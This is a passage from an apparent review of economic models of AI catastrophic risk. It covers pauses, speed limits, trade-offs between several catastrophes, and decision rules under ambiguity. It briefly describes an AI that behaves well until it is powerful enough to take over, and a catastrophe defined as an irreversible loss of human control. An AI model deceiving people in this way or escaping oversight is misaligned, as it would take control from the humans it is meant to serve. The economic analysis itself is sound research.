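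A 2024 draft by Gans sets out the model, which has two periods. Suppose that full adoption of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that harmful AI also does damage of 4, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Suppose also that a laboratory would detect half of all harms. The model then recommends these levels of adoption in the first period:

| Chance that AI is harmful | Can adoption be reversed? | If people learn by using AI | If people learn in the lab |
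|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 27% | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | No | 69% | 0% |
| 27% | No | 45% | 0% |

(The draft's printed formula for partial adoption doesn't follow from the sum it maximises. The figures here come from that sum.)

With a 27% chance of harm, adopting AI leads to a small loss on average in the first period. But if adoption is reversible and everyone uses AI, they find out whether it is harmful, and there is a 73% chance that they can then enjoy the benefits safely. That information is worth the loss. If a laboratory can provide the same information, it is better to wait.

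In Gans's model, people who can learn about AI's harms only by using it should still limit adoption at first if adoption is irreversible. With a 20% chance of harm, they would adopt AI everywhere if they expected to learn nothing. Because they do expect to learn, they keep AI out of nearly a third of the economy until they know more. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary for general readers, concludes that there is "no reason to delay" when people can learn only from real use. In Gans's model, that is true only if adoption is reversible.

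Nobody could learn from extinction, the extreme case of an irreversible harm. Gans says the recent calls for regulation are about less extreme harms, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and his argument is strongest for those. Laboratory tests may miss the long-run effects of a social media algorithm because those effects depend on how millions of people respond. People could still learn something about extinction risk from using AI if dangerous systems caused small accidents first, but a system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to take over would give no such warning.

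Some testing happens between the laboratory and full release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator decide whether to release a system immediately or let its developer test it in a restricted setting first. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to approve or withdraw the system. This works well if a small trial reveals most of what full release would.

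### A speed limit on AI

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both learning by doing and learning by waiting. A firm chooses how far to scale up a technology at each date and can never scale it back down. It learns more as the technology grows and as time passes. The regulator knows less than the firm, and doesn't know what else the firm may learn or exactly how the firm's interests differ from society's.

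One recommended policy is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator sets a maximum scale for the technology, raising it if the news is good enough, and the firm can choose any scale up to that maximum. The regulator finds the limit by working out how fast it would scale up the technology if it made the decision itself, using only its own information.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy gives society a better worst-case result than the speed limit. If the firm goes up to the limit, society does as well as it would have with the regulator in charge. The firm goes more slowly only if it has learned something worrying or expects that it might, and its caution then helps society too. Among policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one the regulator would never want to abandon later, provided the number of possible scales is finite. If the regulator might abandon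 a policy, the firm may speed up or slow down to influence future rules.

Their main model has no safety research, but they show that the result still holds if a dangerous technology can become safe over time. The proof assumes that the firm is at least as keen to scale up as society is, because the firm escapes some of the harm or captures an unusually large share of the gains. A speed limit can't help if firms are too cautious, for example because they bear all the liability and receive only part of the benefit.

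The model has only one firm and produces no numerical estimates. A regulator would still have to work out its own best path, which is the question Acemoglu, Lensman and Gans disagree about. The theorem is therefore more useful for choosing the form of a rule than for deciding how strict it should be.

### Safety progress during a pause

In Jones's launch model, society launches AI now or never. Suppose instead that it can wait, that the economy keeps growing by 2% a year in the meantime, and that safety research cuts the launch risk by 10% a year. After a successful launch, growth rises to 10%, as in Jones's example. With an effective discount rate of 2% and no change in mortality, the best waits are:

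| Risk of extinction if launched today | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 5 years | 23 years |
| 20% | 12 years | 32 years |

People lose less by waiting if the economy grows even without AI. With γ = 2 and a starting risk of 5%, the best wait would be only nine years without that growth. Growth also makes people richer, so the gain from AI shrinks as they wait, by about 2% a year with γ = 2. If the risk starts above the cutoff of 4.9% and safety research cuts it by less than 2% a year, the launch never becomes worthwhile, so the pause should be permanent.

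All of this assumes a known rate of safety progress. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator can promise without knowing it. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, took many of his numbers from proposals that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026. It offered four options for slowing leading AI companies:

- a temporary pause in improving their best systems, with all computing power going to customers
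- minimum shares of computing power for customers and published safety research, for example 70% and 25%
- a rule that companies do AI research only with older models, for example those from nine months earlier
- a limit on the existential risk each company may create, for example 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors

A risk limit of 1% a month would still allow a total risk of about 42% if three companies each stayed at the limit for 18 months.

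Gan's model covers the period from the first AI that can fully automate software engineering to one that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control. A company divides its computing power between serving customers, developing more capable AI and researching safety. The risk of catastrophe includes state risk and transition risk, and safety knowledge lowers both by the same proportion.

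In Gan's scenario, a regulator wants to keep the combined hazard rate of three companies below about 5% a month, and to delay no stage of development by more than a year so that a rival can't catch up. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's hazard rate would be 57 times that limit, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes at least 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17 months, and the regulator has 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

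A policy that Gan calls "learn-then-replay" works if productivity is at least 69% of what he assumes. The company spends a year on safety research alone and then develops its AI at the original pace. Computing power quadruples during that year, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. At 69% productivity, this policy lowers the risk of catastrophe to 8%, but customers receive nothing for 30 months. Over five years, they lose 13% of the value of the AI services they would otherwise have had. If the regulator can be sure that productivity is at least as high as Gan assumes, customers lose 4.1% under a milder version of the policy.

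The model also shows when a pause helps. Let A be the total hazard still ahead, m the share of it that a month of safety research removes, and w the hazard from spending another month with the present system. A short pause lowers the risk if

m × A > w.

At the start of Gan's scenario, m × A is about 0.12 and w is only 0.002, so a month's pause is very valuable. By month 16, pausing for a month does more harm than good with the usual amount of safety research, because the system is already very dangerous and little of the danger that new knowledge could reduce is still ahead. Delaying the pause until better AI can help with safety research makes sense only if that help is large and earlier knowledge would have become outdated. If the research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of early knowledge is lost, the best time for a year's pause is month 9, which would lower the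 risk to 27%, compared with 30% for pausing at once.

Gan stresses that these numbers are judgements, not estimates. The model assumes that companies obey the rules and that assessors can measure the hazard. It also assumes that the danger ends once the final system exists, and it treats the rival's progress as fixed.

### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom favours a short pause once a system exists, but he lists many ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later. It may produce paperwork instead of safety. Research may move underground or to less careful countries, and an exemption for national security could move it into the military. An international agreement could break down amid cheating and accusations. Enforcing a pause might require oppressive surveillance, and a temporary pause could turn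 into a permanent ban. Bostrom doesn't say how likely these outcomes are.

People who favour pausing have answers to some of these objections. The 2023 open letter that Gans quotes called for a public and verifiable six-month pause that included all the key developers, with governments stepping in if they refused. If governments can enforce it, such a pause would prevent research from moving to another company that needs the same scarce chips. Gans cites work suggesting that inspectors can detect large amounts of computing power and tell training apart from serving customers. Safety research is harder to tell apart from capability research, so a company could keep advancing capabilities while claiming to do safety work.

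The letter also asked for a pause only in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Such a narrow pause gives up fewer benefits and needs less surveillance than a pause in all AI development. The objection that a pause could come too early is harder to answer. Gan's early pauses work well partly because they begin when AI can already automate software engineering. A pause years before that might not produce nearly as much useful research.

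Another danger is an overhang, in which chips and better methods pile up during a pause and AI then advances very quickly once the pause ends. In Gan's model, an overhang can reduce risk because the company spends less time with each dangerous system on the way to the final one. A year's pause at the start lowers the risk of catastrophe in the model by nearly 5 percentage points, even if safety research achieves nothing. This result depends on each step being equally dangerous at any speed. If faster steps are much more dangerous, the overhang increases risk, and society also has less time to adapt to each new system.

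If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down throughout instead of pausing at the start adds state risk. In that case, the rule in Gan's scenario that reserves 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety raises the risk by about 5 percentage points.

### What would an extra year or two have to achieve?

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei argues, according to Gan, that slowing the growth of AI's abilities could give researchers an extra year or two for safety work. They could use the time to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, to understand how the systems work inside, and to test them. Amodei also thinks that today's models make such research far more productive than it was a few years ago.

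How far the risk must fall to justify a delay depends on what is lost by waiting. With a starting risk of 10% and a two-year delay, a planner with log utility who cares about faster growth would break even if the risk fell to 8.9%. If AI would prevent all deaths from its launch, and only people alive today count, the risk would have to fall to about 8.6%. In either case, safety research would have to cut the risk by only 6% or 7% a year.

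With γ = 2 and no gain in lifespans, the delay is worthwhile even if safety research achieves nothing, because postponing a 10% chance of extinction by two years is worth as much as the AI growth lost in that time. But the planner still shouldn't launch after the two years unless the risk has fallen by more than half, to below 4.7%.

Gan's scenario starts from a much higher risk, so a delay can reduce it by more. The next table applies his formula to a pause at the start of the 18 months, with computing power moved from capability research to safety.

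| Productivity of safety research, compared with Gan's assumption | Risk after a one-year pause | Risk after a two-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 15% | 3% |
| Half | 38% | 16% |
| A tenth | 68% | 61% |
| None | 76% | 76% |

Without a pause, the risk is 75% in every row. If Gan's assumption is right, a two-year pause would reduce the risk enormously, but if it is ten times too optimistic, the risk would still be extreme after it. Gan chose his value so that a year's delay with the usual amount of safety research would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, which is what the AI Futures Project judged strict regulation could achieve, so the table can't be used to confirm that judgement.

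A second year of pause would also be harder to achieve than the first. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped improving its best systems. A two-year pause would therefore use up the whole lead unless the rival slowed down too.

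## What if AI adds one catastrophe and removes others?

A pause postpones the danger from AI, but it also postpones any help AI could give against pandemics, nuclear war and other threats. If powerful AI reduced those other threats enough, launching it could improve humanity's chance of survival even though the launch itself might kill everyone. To find out whether it would, a planner has to weigh several catastrophes at once, the problem that Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck studied.

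### Why the benefits do not add up

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, measure the benefit of preventing a catastrophe by society's willingness to pay, which is the largest share of consumption that people would give up, now and forever, to prevent it. In their simplest example, two catastrophes will both strike at a known future date unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption. People consume 1 unit today. At the later date they will consume 1 unit if neither catastrophe happens, a half if one does and a quarter if both do. With γ = 2 and no discounting, total utility is

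−(1/consumption today + 1/consumption later),

which comes to −5 if society does nothing.

Preventing either one of the two catastrophes is worth 40% of consumption, but preventing both is worth 60%, less than the sum of the two. If the second catastrophe did not exist, preventing the first would be worth only 33%. This is because people expect a poorer future when they also face the second threat, and poorer people lose more utility when their consumption halves.

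Now suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, since people would give up as much as 40% to prevent one catastrophe. Preventing one raises total utility from −5 to −4.62, but preventing both raises it only to −4.73, so society should prevent only one. After paying for the first project, people have 65% of their consumption left, and giving up 35% of that would lower their utility by more than the second project would raise it.

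In the full model, catastrophes strike at random, can strike repeatedly, and cut consumption by a random proportion each time. Let w be the willingness to pay to prevent a catastrophe and τ the cost of preventing it, both as shares of consumption. Martin and Pindyck convert these into utility:

B = (1 − w)^(1−γ) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−γ) − 1.

Society should then prevent whichever set of catastrophes gives the highest value of

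(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s).

"Averting Catastrophes: The Strange Economics of Scylla and Charybdis" shows that when a society prevents several catastrophes, the benefits add but the costs multiply. A society that already prevents one catastrophe should prevent a second only if B₂/K₂, the ratio of the second project's benefit to its cost, is above 1 + B₁, where B₁ is the benefit of the first project. The larger that first benefit, the higher the ratio the second project needs. With log utility this interaction disappears, and it is enough to check whether each project's benefit exceeds its cost.

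The rule can lead to surprising choices. Suppose γ is 2 and there are three possible catastrophes, A, B and C. Preventing A is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%. Preventing B is worth 37.5% and costs 20%, and the same is true of C.

| Catastrophes prevented | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| A | 1.33 |
| B and C | 1.41 |
| A, B and C | 1.37 |

If society could prevent only one catastrophe, it should prevent A. But when it can prevent more than one, the best plan is to prevent B and C and not A, so a government that began with the most valuable single project would start with the wrong one.

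Martin and Pindyck also tried rough figures for seven real threats. With γ = 2, the sums society would pay to prevent each threat separately add up to 46% of consumption, but it would pay only 34% to prevent all seven. Under their rule, society should prevent five and accept earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With γ = 4, it should prevent the climate catastrophe and accept bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. They stress that the inputs are speculative. The results are also hard to act on because they change so much with γ.

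AI could act on many threats at once, and the model can represent that. When one policy prevents several catastrophes, Martin and Pindyck treat them as a single catastrophe with a combined rate of arrival, so the benefits still add up but society pays only once. If one technology prevented A, B and C for the 33% that A alone costs, the score would be 2.13. The same mathematics covers "bonanzas", their term for projects that make good events more likely. AI might be both a bonanza and a defence, but the new catastrophe it adds has to be counted against those benefits.

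### From lost consumption to lost lives

In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020 working paper, published in The Economic Journal in 2021), Martin and Pindyck add catastrophes that kill people but leave the survivors' consumption unchanged. They convert deaths into lost consumption using the value of a statistical life, which they set at seven times lifetime consumption. With γ = 2, a death is then as bad as an 88% cut in one living person's consumption. An event that kills 5% of the population is as bad as a 26% cut in everyone's.

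They apply this to pandemics. Suppose a pandemic strikes every 50 years on average and typically kills 4% of people, roughly the American death rate in the 1918 flu. With γ = 3, society should be willing to give up about 10% of consumption forever to end the threat. About two-fifths of this comes from the background risk of deep recessions, which people would pay another large sum to avoid. If pandemics came twice as often and recessions did more total damage, society should be willing to give up 18% of consumption to end pandemics.

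These sums depend on the value assigned to a life, and roughly halve if that value is three times lifetime consumption instead of seven. Martin and Pindyck also concede that values based on tiny risks overstate what a whole society would pay when many lives are at stake. Their value of life, added up across the American population, comes to about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times what the country will produce over the next 40 years.

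Studies of AI risk seldom account for what people would also pay to avert other catastrophes. Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% risk of extinction. Martin and Pindyck's society would pay 10% to end pandemics and 23% to end deep recessions. The three figures total more than 100%. They shouldn't literally be added because they come from different utility functions, but each is the most that people would pay if they had not already paid for the others.

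### Why wealth drops out

In Jones's models, richer people will give up a larger share of their income for safety. Martin and Pindyck's model leaves this out because every loss is a proportion of consumption. With CRRA utility and no constant ū, multiplying everyone's consumption by ten multiplies the utility of every outcome by the same factor. The factor cancels when the planner compares outcomes, so a society that would pay 10% of its consumption to end pandemics would still pay 10% if it were ten times as rich. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make this point when they explain why their model differs.

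Adding deaths does not bring the effect back, because Martin and Pindyck fix the value of life at a constant multiple of wealth. In Jones's model with γ = 2, by contrast, a tenfold rise in consumption raises the value of a year of life from 6 to 69 times annual consumption. Martin and Pindyck see no need for the constant ū because they want to measure the loss from a catastrophe today, rather than how spending on safety should change with income. Omitting ū is reasonable for pandemics at present incomes but poorly suited to AI, which might multiply incomes and so make people more willing to pay for defences against other catastrophes.

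The 2015 model is similarly limited on costs, because it assumes that preventing each catastrophe takes a fixed share of consumption, however large the economy becomes. In a 2020 draft, Aschenbrenner calls this a "knife-edge" assumption, because spending a constant share of consumption on prevention holds risk constant only if growth itself makes the world neither safer nor more dangerous.

Extinction also reverses one of Martin and Pindyck's results. If two independent dangers each have a 50% chance of ending humanity, the chance of survival is 25%. Removing one danger raises that chance to 50%, a gain of 25 percentage points, while removing both raises it to 100%, a gain of 75. The benefit of removing both is now greater than the sum of the benefits of removing each alone, because saving humanity from one danger achieves little if the other kills everyone. Paying for both still leaves people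 poorer, as in the original model. The interaction is tiny for risks of around 1%, but it means that an AI that removed other threats to humanity would also make its own safety more valuable.

### When a dangerous launch lowers the total risk

Consider a planner who cares only about whether humanity survives the next T years. Without AI, the hazard rate from everything else is b, so the chance of survival is e^(−bT). Launching AI brings a one-time risk p and changes the background hazard to b′, so the chance becomes (1 − p) × e^(−b′T). The launch lowers the total chance of catastrophe if

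p < 1 − e^(−(b − b′)T).

With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, an AI that removed all of it and a horizon of 100 years, the break-even risk is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. A planner with no interest in wealth or longer lives would then accept a launch risk of up to 9.5%. The answer changes quickly if AI removes less:

| Background hazard after AI, per year | Break-even risk over 30 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
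|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.05% | 1.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.09% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2% | None | None | None |

An AI that removed only a tenth of the other risks would justify a launch risk of about 1% over a century. In the last row, AI doubles the background hazard, so even a perfectly safe launch would cut humanity's chance of surviving the century from 90% to 82%.

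The long-horizon figures assume that the world without AI never becomes safer. If the background hazard would have fallen by 2% a year anyway, an AI that removed it at once would justify a risk of only 4.2% over a century and 4.9% over all time. Cheaper defences would also lower the justifiable risk. If the pandemic measures on Shulman and Thornley's list could halve the hazard without AI, AI would have only half as much to remove.

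Discounting gives less weight to welfare in the distant future. The 0.1% hazard raises Jones's effective discount rate from 2% to 2.1%, so an AI that only removed that hazard would raise the value of a constant flow of welfare by 5%. The cutoff for acceptable AI risk is then 4.8%, almost the same as the risk Jones's planner with γ = 2 would accept for growth of 10% a year.

The formula also compares launching now with never launching. Binder's planner faced the same background hazard but could wait for safety research, and launched only when the risk was about 1%.

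### How much other risk is there to remove?

The best-known estimates come from *The Precipice*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who discusses it in the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). The book puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 6, and the chance of one caused by AI at 1 in 10. If the risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe from all other causes is about 7.4%, or slightly under 0.08% a year. On these figures, AI would raise the total risk even if it removed every other danger at launch, because the 10% risk it adds is larger than the 7.4% it would remove.

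The launch risk that AI could justify depends on which other risks it would remove. Ord puts the risk from nuclear war and from climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, and from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000. An AI that ended all three would justify a launch risk of only about 0.2%. Other natural dangers add little. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite research that puts the natural extinction rate below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century. Engineered pandemics, at 1 in 30, account for almost half of the non-AI total, and most of the rest comes from man-made dangers that Ord groups as unforeseen or uncategorised. To be worth a launch risk of several percent, AI would have to protect people from new technologies, including ones it might help create.

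*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his numbers are meant to show "the right order of magnitude", so he did not intend them for such fine calculations. If the non-AI risk were 20% instead of 7.4%, removing all of it would justify accepting Ord's 10% risk from AI, but if it were 1%, removing it would not come close to doing so.

His estimates are also old, and so are those from the tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The tournament brought together experts on these dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and ended in October 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. Forecasts from that time can help to set b, but they are a poor guide to how much today's AI changes it.

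### Reducer or multiplier?

Some newer evidence suggests that AI multiplies biological risk. In a 2025 survey by the same institute, experts put the yearly probability of a man-made epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% with advances in AI capabilities. These figures are judgements, and an epidemic is very far from extinction. Someone who needs AI to make a pathogen may be unlikely to make one that kills everybody.

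But a similar increase at the extreme end would reverse the case for AI as a defence. If AI multiplied Ord's risk from engineered pandemics by five and left the other non-AI risks alone, the background hazard would rise from 0.08% to 0.21% a year. Humanity's chance of surviving those dangers for a century would fall from 93% to 81%, before counting any risk from AI itself. Ord's pandemic figure may already include some of the risk that AI adds, in which case this calculation counts part of the increase twice.

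AI could reduce catastrophic risk overall by lowering the risks that exist without it. It could help researchers detect a new disease early and design a vaccine, and the wealth it creates could pay for other defences. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that even advances in game theory might reduce the threat of nuclear war.

Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more probably depends on the threat. An AI that finds software flaws can help its owner repair them before anyone else notices, and one repair can protect millions of machines. But an attacker needs only one important unrepaired system, and hospitals and power companies can be slow to update theirs. Biology looks worse for defenders, because a pathogen spreads by itself while a vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics. Physical measures such as better air filters and protective equipment would narrow that gap, since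 they work against diseases nobody has identified yet.

Both readings could be right at different times. Suppose AI raises the background hazard from 0.1% to 0.5% a year for 20 years, until defences catch up, and then eliminates it. Over a century, the extra danger cancels the later safety, so the break-even launch risk is zero. If defences catch up in 10 years, the break-even risk is 4.9%. Over 1,000 years, it is 59% even if defences take 20 years. The safe years therefore matter more to a planner who counts distant generations than to one who counts only people alive today.

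Weaker AI systems may also raise the background hazard before a more powerful one is ready. If they raised it to 0.3% a year and a powerful AI could remove all of it, the break-even risk over a century would rise from 9.5% to 26%. The hazard added by earlier systems would then be a reason to launch the next one sooner. But restricting the weaker systems might bring the hazard back down without a launch, so a planner should compare the launch with that option too.

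## What should be done when the probabilities are unknown?

Nobody has measured the chance that a powerful AI would kill everyone, or how dangerous the world would be without one. A planner can still use expected utility despite much of this ignorance. Suppose the planner thinks the one-time risk of a launch is equally likely to be 1% or 30%. The chance of extinction is then the average, 15.5%, and the planner compares it with the cutoff as if it were a known risk.

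Averaging a yearly hazard takes more care. If the hazard rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, humanity's chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 18%. At the average rate of 0.55%, it would be only 0.4%. Nearly all of the 18% comes from the case where the rate is 0.1%, so a planner who puts the average rate into a formula will badly undervalue the long future.

Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that the expected loss from some catastrophes is infinite, so analysts cannot work with an average.

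### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's argument concerns probability distributions with fat tails, in which the chance of an outcome falls more slowly than exponentially as the outcome gets more extreme.

Let y be the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's, so y = −1 means a fall to 37% of the present level. With CRRA utility, an extra unit of consumption is worth e^(−γy), which grows exponentially as y falls. Weitzman uses the average of this value to measure how much an uncertain future should worry people now.

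If y follows a normal distribution with a known mean μ and standard deviation s, the average is finite:

e^(−γμ + γ²s²/2).

But nobody knows s. Weitzman's planner estimates it from n observations, starting from a prior belief that gives each value of s a weight of s^(−k), where a larger k stands for stronger prior knowledge. Averaging over all the values s might have turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has much fatter tails. Far out in the bad tail, each outcome contributes roughly

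e^(γ|y|) × |y|^(−(n+k)).

The exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the sum is infinite however many observations the planner has.

Weitzman removes the infinity by setting a floor, the level of consumption at which people die. He ties the floor to λ, the value of a life as a multiple of consumption, which he extends to include something like the value of civilisation. With γ = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption. Under the dismal theorem, the expected value of extra future consumption rises without limit as λ does. In his example, with λ at 1,000, people would give up 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. The same formula gives 33% if λ is 100, and 3% if it is 6, Jones's figure for a year of life.

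### Objections to the theorem

*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) mainly criticizes the assumption that consumption near zero is infinitely bad. A society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2011) similarly argues that with CRRA utility, fat tails imply that people should sacrifice nearly all of GDP to cut emissions, but that the expected loss is finite once marginal utility has an upper bound. A thin-tailed distribution can then justify paying more than a fat-tailed one. Antony Millner, who reviewed the criticisms in 2013, also thought those aimed at the utility function were the strongest.

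A rough calculation supports them. With γ at 2 and n + k at 30, the terms far out in Weitzman's sum start to grow only once consumption has fallen to about a three-millionth of today's level. For an average American that is less than two cents a year, and everybody would have starved long before consumption fell that low.

Nordhaus also checked how fat the tail has been in practice, using changes in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by more than half in about 1% of cases. Deeper falls were rare enough that, by his calculation, γ would have to be at least 4 for the result to be infinite. (Under the standard definition of the exponent he estimates, the threshold is 3, and his figure for falls of over 70% would lower it to about 2.4, with a wide margin of error.) We can learn little about AI from this evidence, because every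 country in the data had survivors.

He also objects that the theorem contains no policies. If no policy could prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes shouldn't affect the choice between policies.

Weitzman responds that replacing infinity with a large finite number does not solve the problem, because the number then depends on a bound that nobody understands. He described himself as far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics (Weitzman, 2011). The basic idea applies well to AI, where Growiec and Prettner's very low cutoff comes mostly from a value of life that nobody has observed.

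### Is extinction an infinite loss?

The theorem doesn't apply to most of the AI models. They set welfare after extinction to zero, so the loss from extinction is the welfare humanity would otherwise have had. If that total is finite, the expected loss can't exceed it, because no probability is higher than 1.

The expected loss could again be infinite if the planner did not discount the future and thought that the future population might be unlimited, or if some outcomes could be arbitrarily worse than extinction. But with γ below 1, fat-tailed uncertainty about growth makes the expected gain from AI infinite too, and comparing the two then gives the planner no answer.

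Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen possible catastrophes, but he thought climate change was more worrying than any of them. He was less afraid of asteroids because astronomers have plenty of data on them, and less afraid of genetically modified crops because countless mutations have already undergone natural selection. Neither kind of evidence exists for an AI more capable than any human.

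### Rules for unknown odds

Economists distinguish risk, where the odds are known, from ambiguity, where there is no agreed probability. Most people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with 100 balls in unknown proportions. They also prefer the first urn when betting on black, and no single belief about the second urn can explain both choices. Weitzman thought a separate aversion to ambiguity might be unnecessary because expected utility already makes people fear fat tails, but that argument is unpersuasive when the loss has a limit.

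To compare the main decision rules, suppose that welfare is 100 after a successful launch, 95 without AI and zero after extinction. If the planner knew the risk of extinction, they would launch only if it was below 5%. Now suppose they know only that the risk is either 1% or 30%. Expected welfare from launching is 99 in the first case and 70 in the second, which is 4 more or 25 less than without AI. A planner who maximises expected utility therefore launches if the probability that the risk is 30%, q, is below 4/29, or about 13.8%.

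Maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, judges each option by the lowest expected utility it has under any probability the planner considers possible. The launch scores 70 and staying without AI scores 95, so the planner never launches, however small q is.

Smooth ambiguity aversion, from a 2005 paper by Peter Klibanoff and colleagues, keeps q but penalises the spread between the two cases. The planner applies a function such as W^(1−η)/(1−η) to 99 and 70, then averages the results. A higher η means more aversion to ambiguity, and as η rises without limit, the advice approaches that of maxmin.

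Robust control, which Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought into economics, starts from a benchmark model that the planner half trusts. *An integral transformation approach to differential games* (2025), which applies it to climate policy, describes a "malevolent player" who picks the worst version of the model but pays a penalty for straying from the benchmark. In the AI example, this opponent replaces q with a q′ chosen to minimise

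99(1 − q′) + 70q′ + θ × R,

where R is the relative entropy between q′ and q, a measure of how far apart they are, and θ is the size of the penalty. If q is 10% and θ is 50, the opponent raises the probability to 17%, the launch scores 95.2 and the planner goes ahead. If θ is 20, the opponent raises it to 32%, the score falls to 93.4 and the planner refuses.

Under minimax regret, the planner chooses the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best alternative is smallest. Launching could fall short by 25 and refusing by only 4, so the planner refuses.

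The next table gives the highest q at which each planner would launch. The last column instead uses a cutoff of 29%, Jones's figure for an AI that halves mortality and raises growth to 10% when γ is 2. With that cutoff, welfare without AI is 71.

| Rule | Cutoff of 5% | Cutoff of 29% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 13.8% | 97% |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion, η = 2 | 10.2% | 95% |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion, η = 10 | 2.1% | 87% |
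| Robust control, θ = 50 | 10.6% | 96% |
| Robust control, θ = 10 | 2.9% | 90% |
| Maxmin | Never launches | Never launches |
| Minimax regret | Never launches | Always launches |

Maxmin looks unreasonable in the last column, where its planner gives up a possible gain of 28 to avoid a possible loss of 1, even if the dangerous case is very unlikely. The rule also lets the highest estimate of the risk determine the decision. Some prominent people's guesses at the probability of AI doom are above 95%, and a maxmin planner who took all such guesses seriously would refuse almost any launch. Minimax regret takes into account the gains that refusing might forgo, but it also ignores all evidence about q. In this example it gives the same advice as assuming that the two cases are equally likely.

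Minimax regret gives a more attractive recommendation for a new drug, because the drug can be given to only some patients. A health authority with the same gains and losses could limit its regret, whichever case was true, by treating 4/29 (about 14%) of its patients. This option isn't available for superintelligence, because launching it for some people would expose everyone to the danger.

### When the world without AI is uncertain too

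All of the cautious answers above assume that the value of the world without AI is certain. Suppose instead that this world is worth 95 only if humanity avoids extinction from other causes, that the risk of such extinction could be anything from zero to 40%, and that a successful AI would remove that risk. The worst case without AI is now 57 and the worst case with it is still 70, so the maxmin planner launches. The minimax-regret planner also launches, because refusing could now lose 42.

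Aversion to ambiguity therefore counts against whichever option has the worse possibilities, whether that is launching or stopping. In this example, the maxmin planner launches once the highest plausible risk without AI passes 26%, and the minimax-regret planner launches once it passes 22%. Both thresholds are well above the roughly 7% that Toby Ord's estimates imply for this century, but a planner who looks further ahead might find them plausible.

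The result also depends on AI removing all of the other danger. If it removed only half, the worst case after a launch would be a 30% risk from AI followed by a 20% risk from everything else. That case is worth 56, so the maxmin planner would again refuse to launch.

### The precautionary principle

In its strict form, the precautionary principle forbids anything that might cause a catastrophe until someone shows that it is safe. If the world without AI is safe, the principle forbids the launch, as maxmin does. If that world might also end in extinction, the principle also forbids staying without AI, so it gives no way to choose. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known critic of the principle on these grounds.

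Weitzman called his theorem a "generalized precautionary principle", but he wondered whether applying it literally would "freeze all progress". He also asked how to weigh the bad tail of climate change against the bad tails of proposed remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering, and admitted he did not know the full answer.

A milder version only places the burden of proof on those who want to launch. In the example with a cutoff of 5%, they would have to show that the 30% case has a probability below about 14%, or below 2% for a planner who strongly dislikes ambiguity. The criticism is weaker against this version because launching is irreversible, while people can work on pandemics and nuclear weapons without launching, and a delay may produce evidence about which case is true. But if no test could ever distinguish the two cases, the burden of proof would amount to a permanent ban.

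### Whose probabilities?

The main economic models of AI risk hardly use these rules. Jones's simulations draw the unknown numbers from chosen ranges and average the results. Growiec and Prettner vary the probabilities but treat them as known in each calculation. They find that with γ = 2, a planner who already faces one kind of AI risk often accepts none of another. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit is closer to these rules because it protects society against the worst case of what a firm might know or want. The gap extends beyond AI. Charles Manski observes in *Credible Social Planning under Uncertainty* that researchers have generally assumed planners know enough to find the best action.

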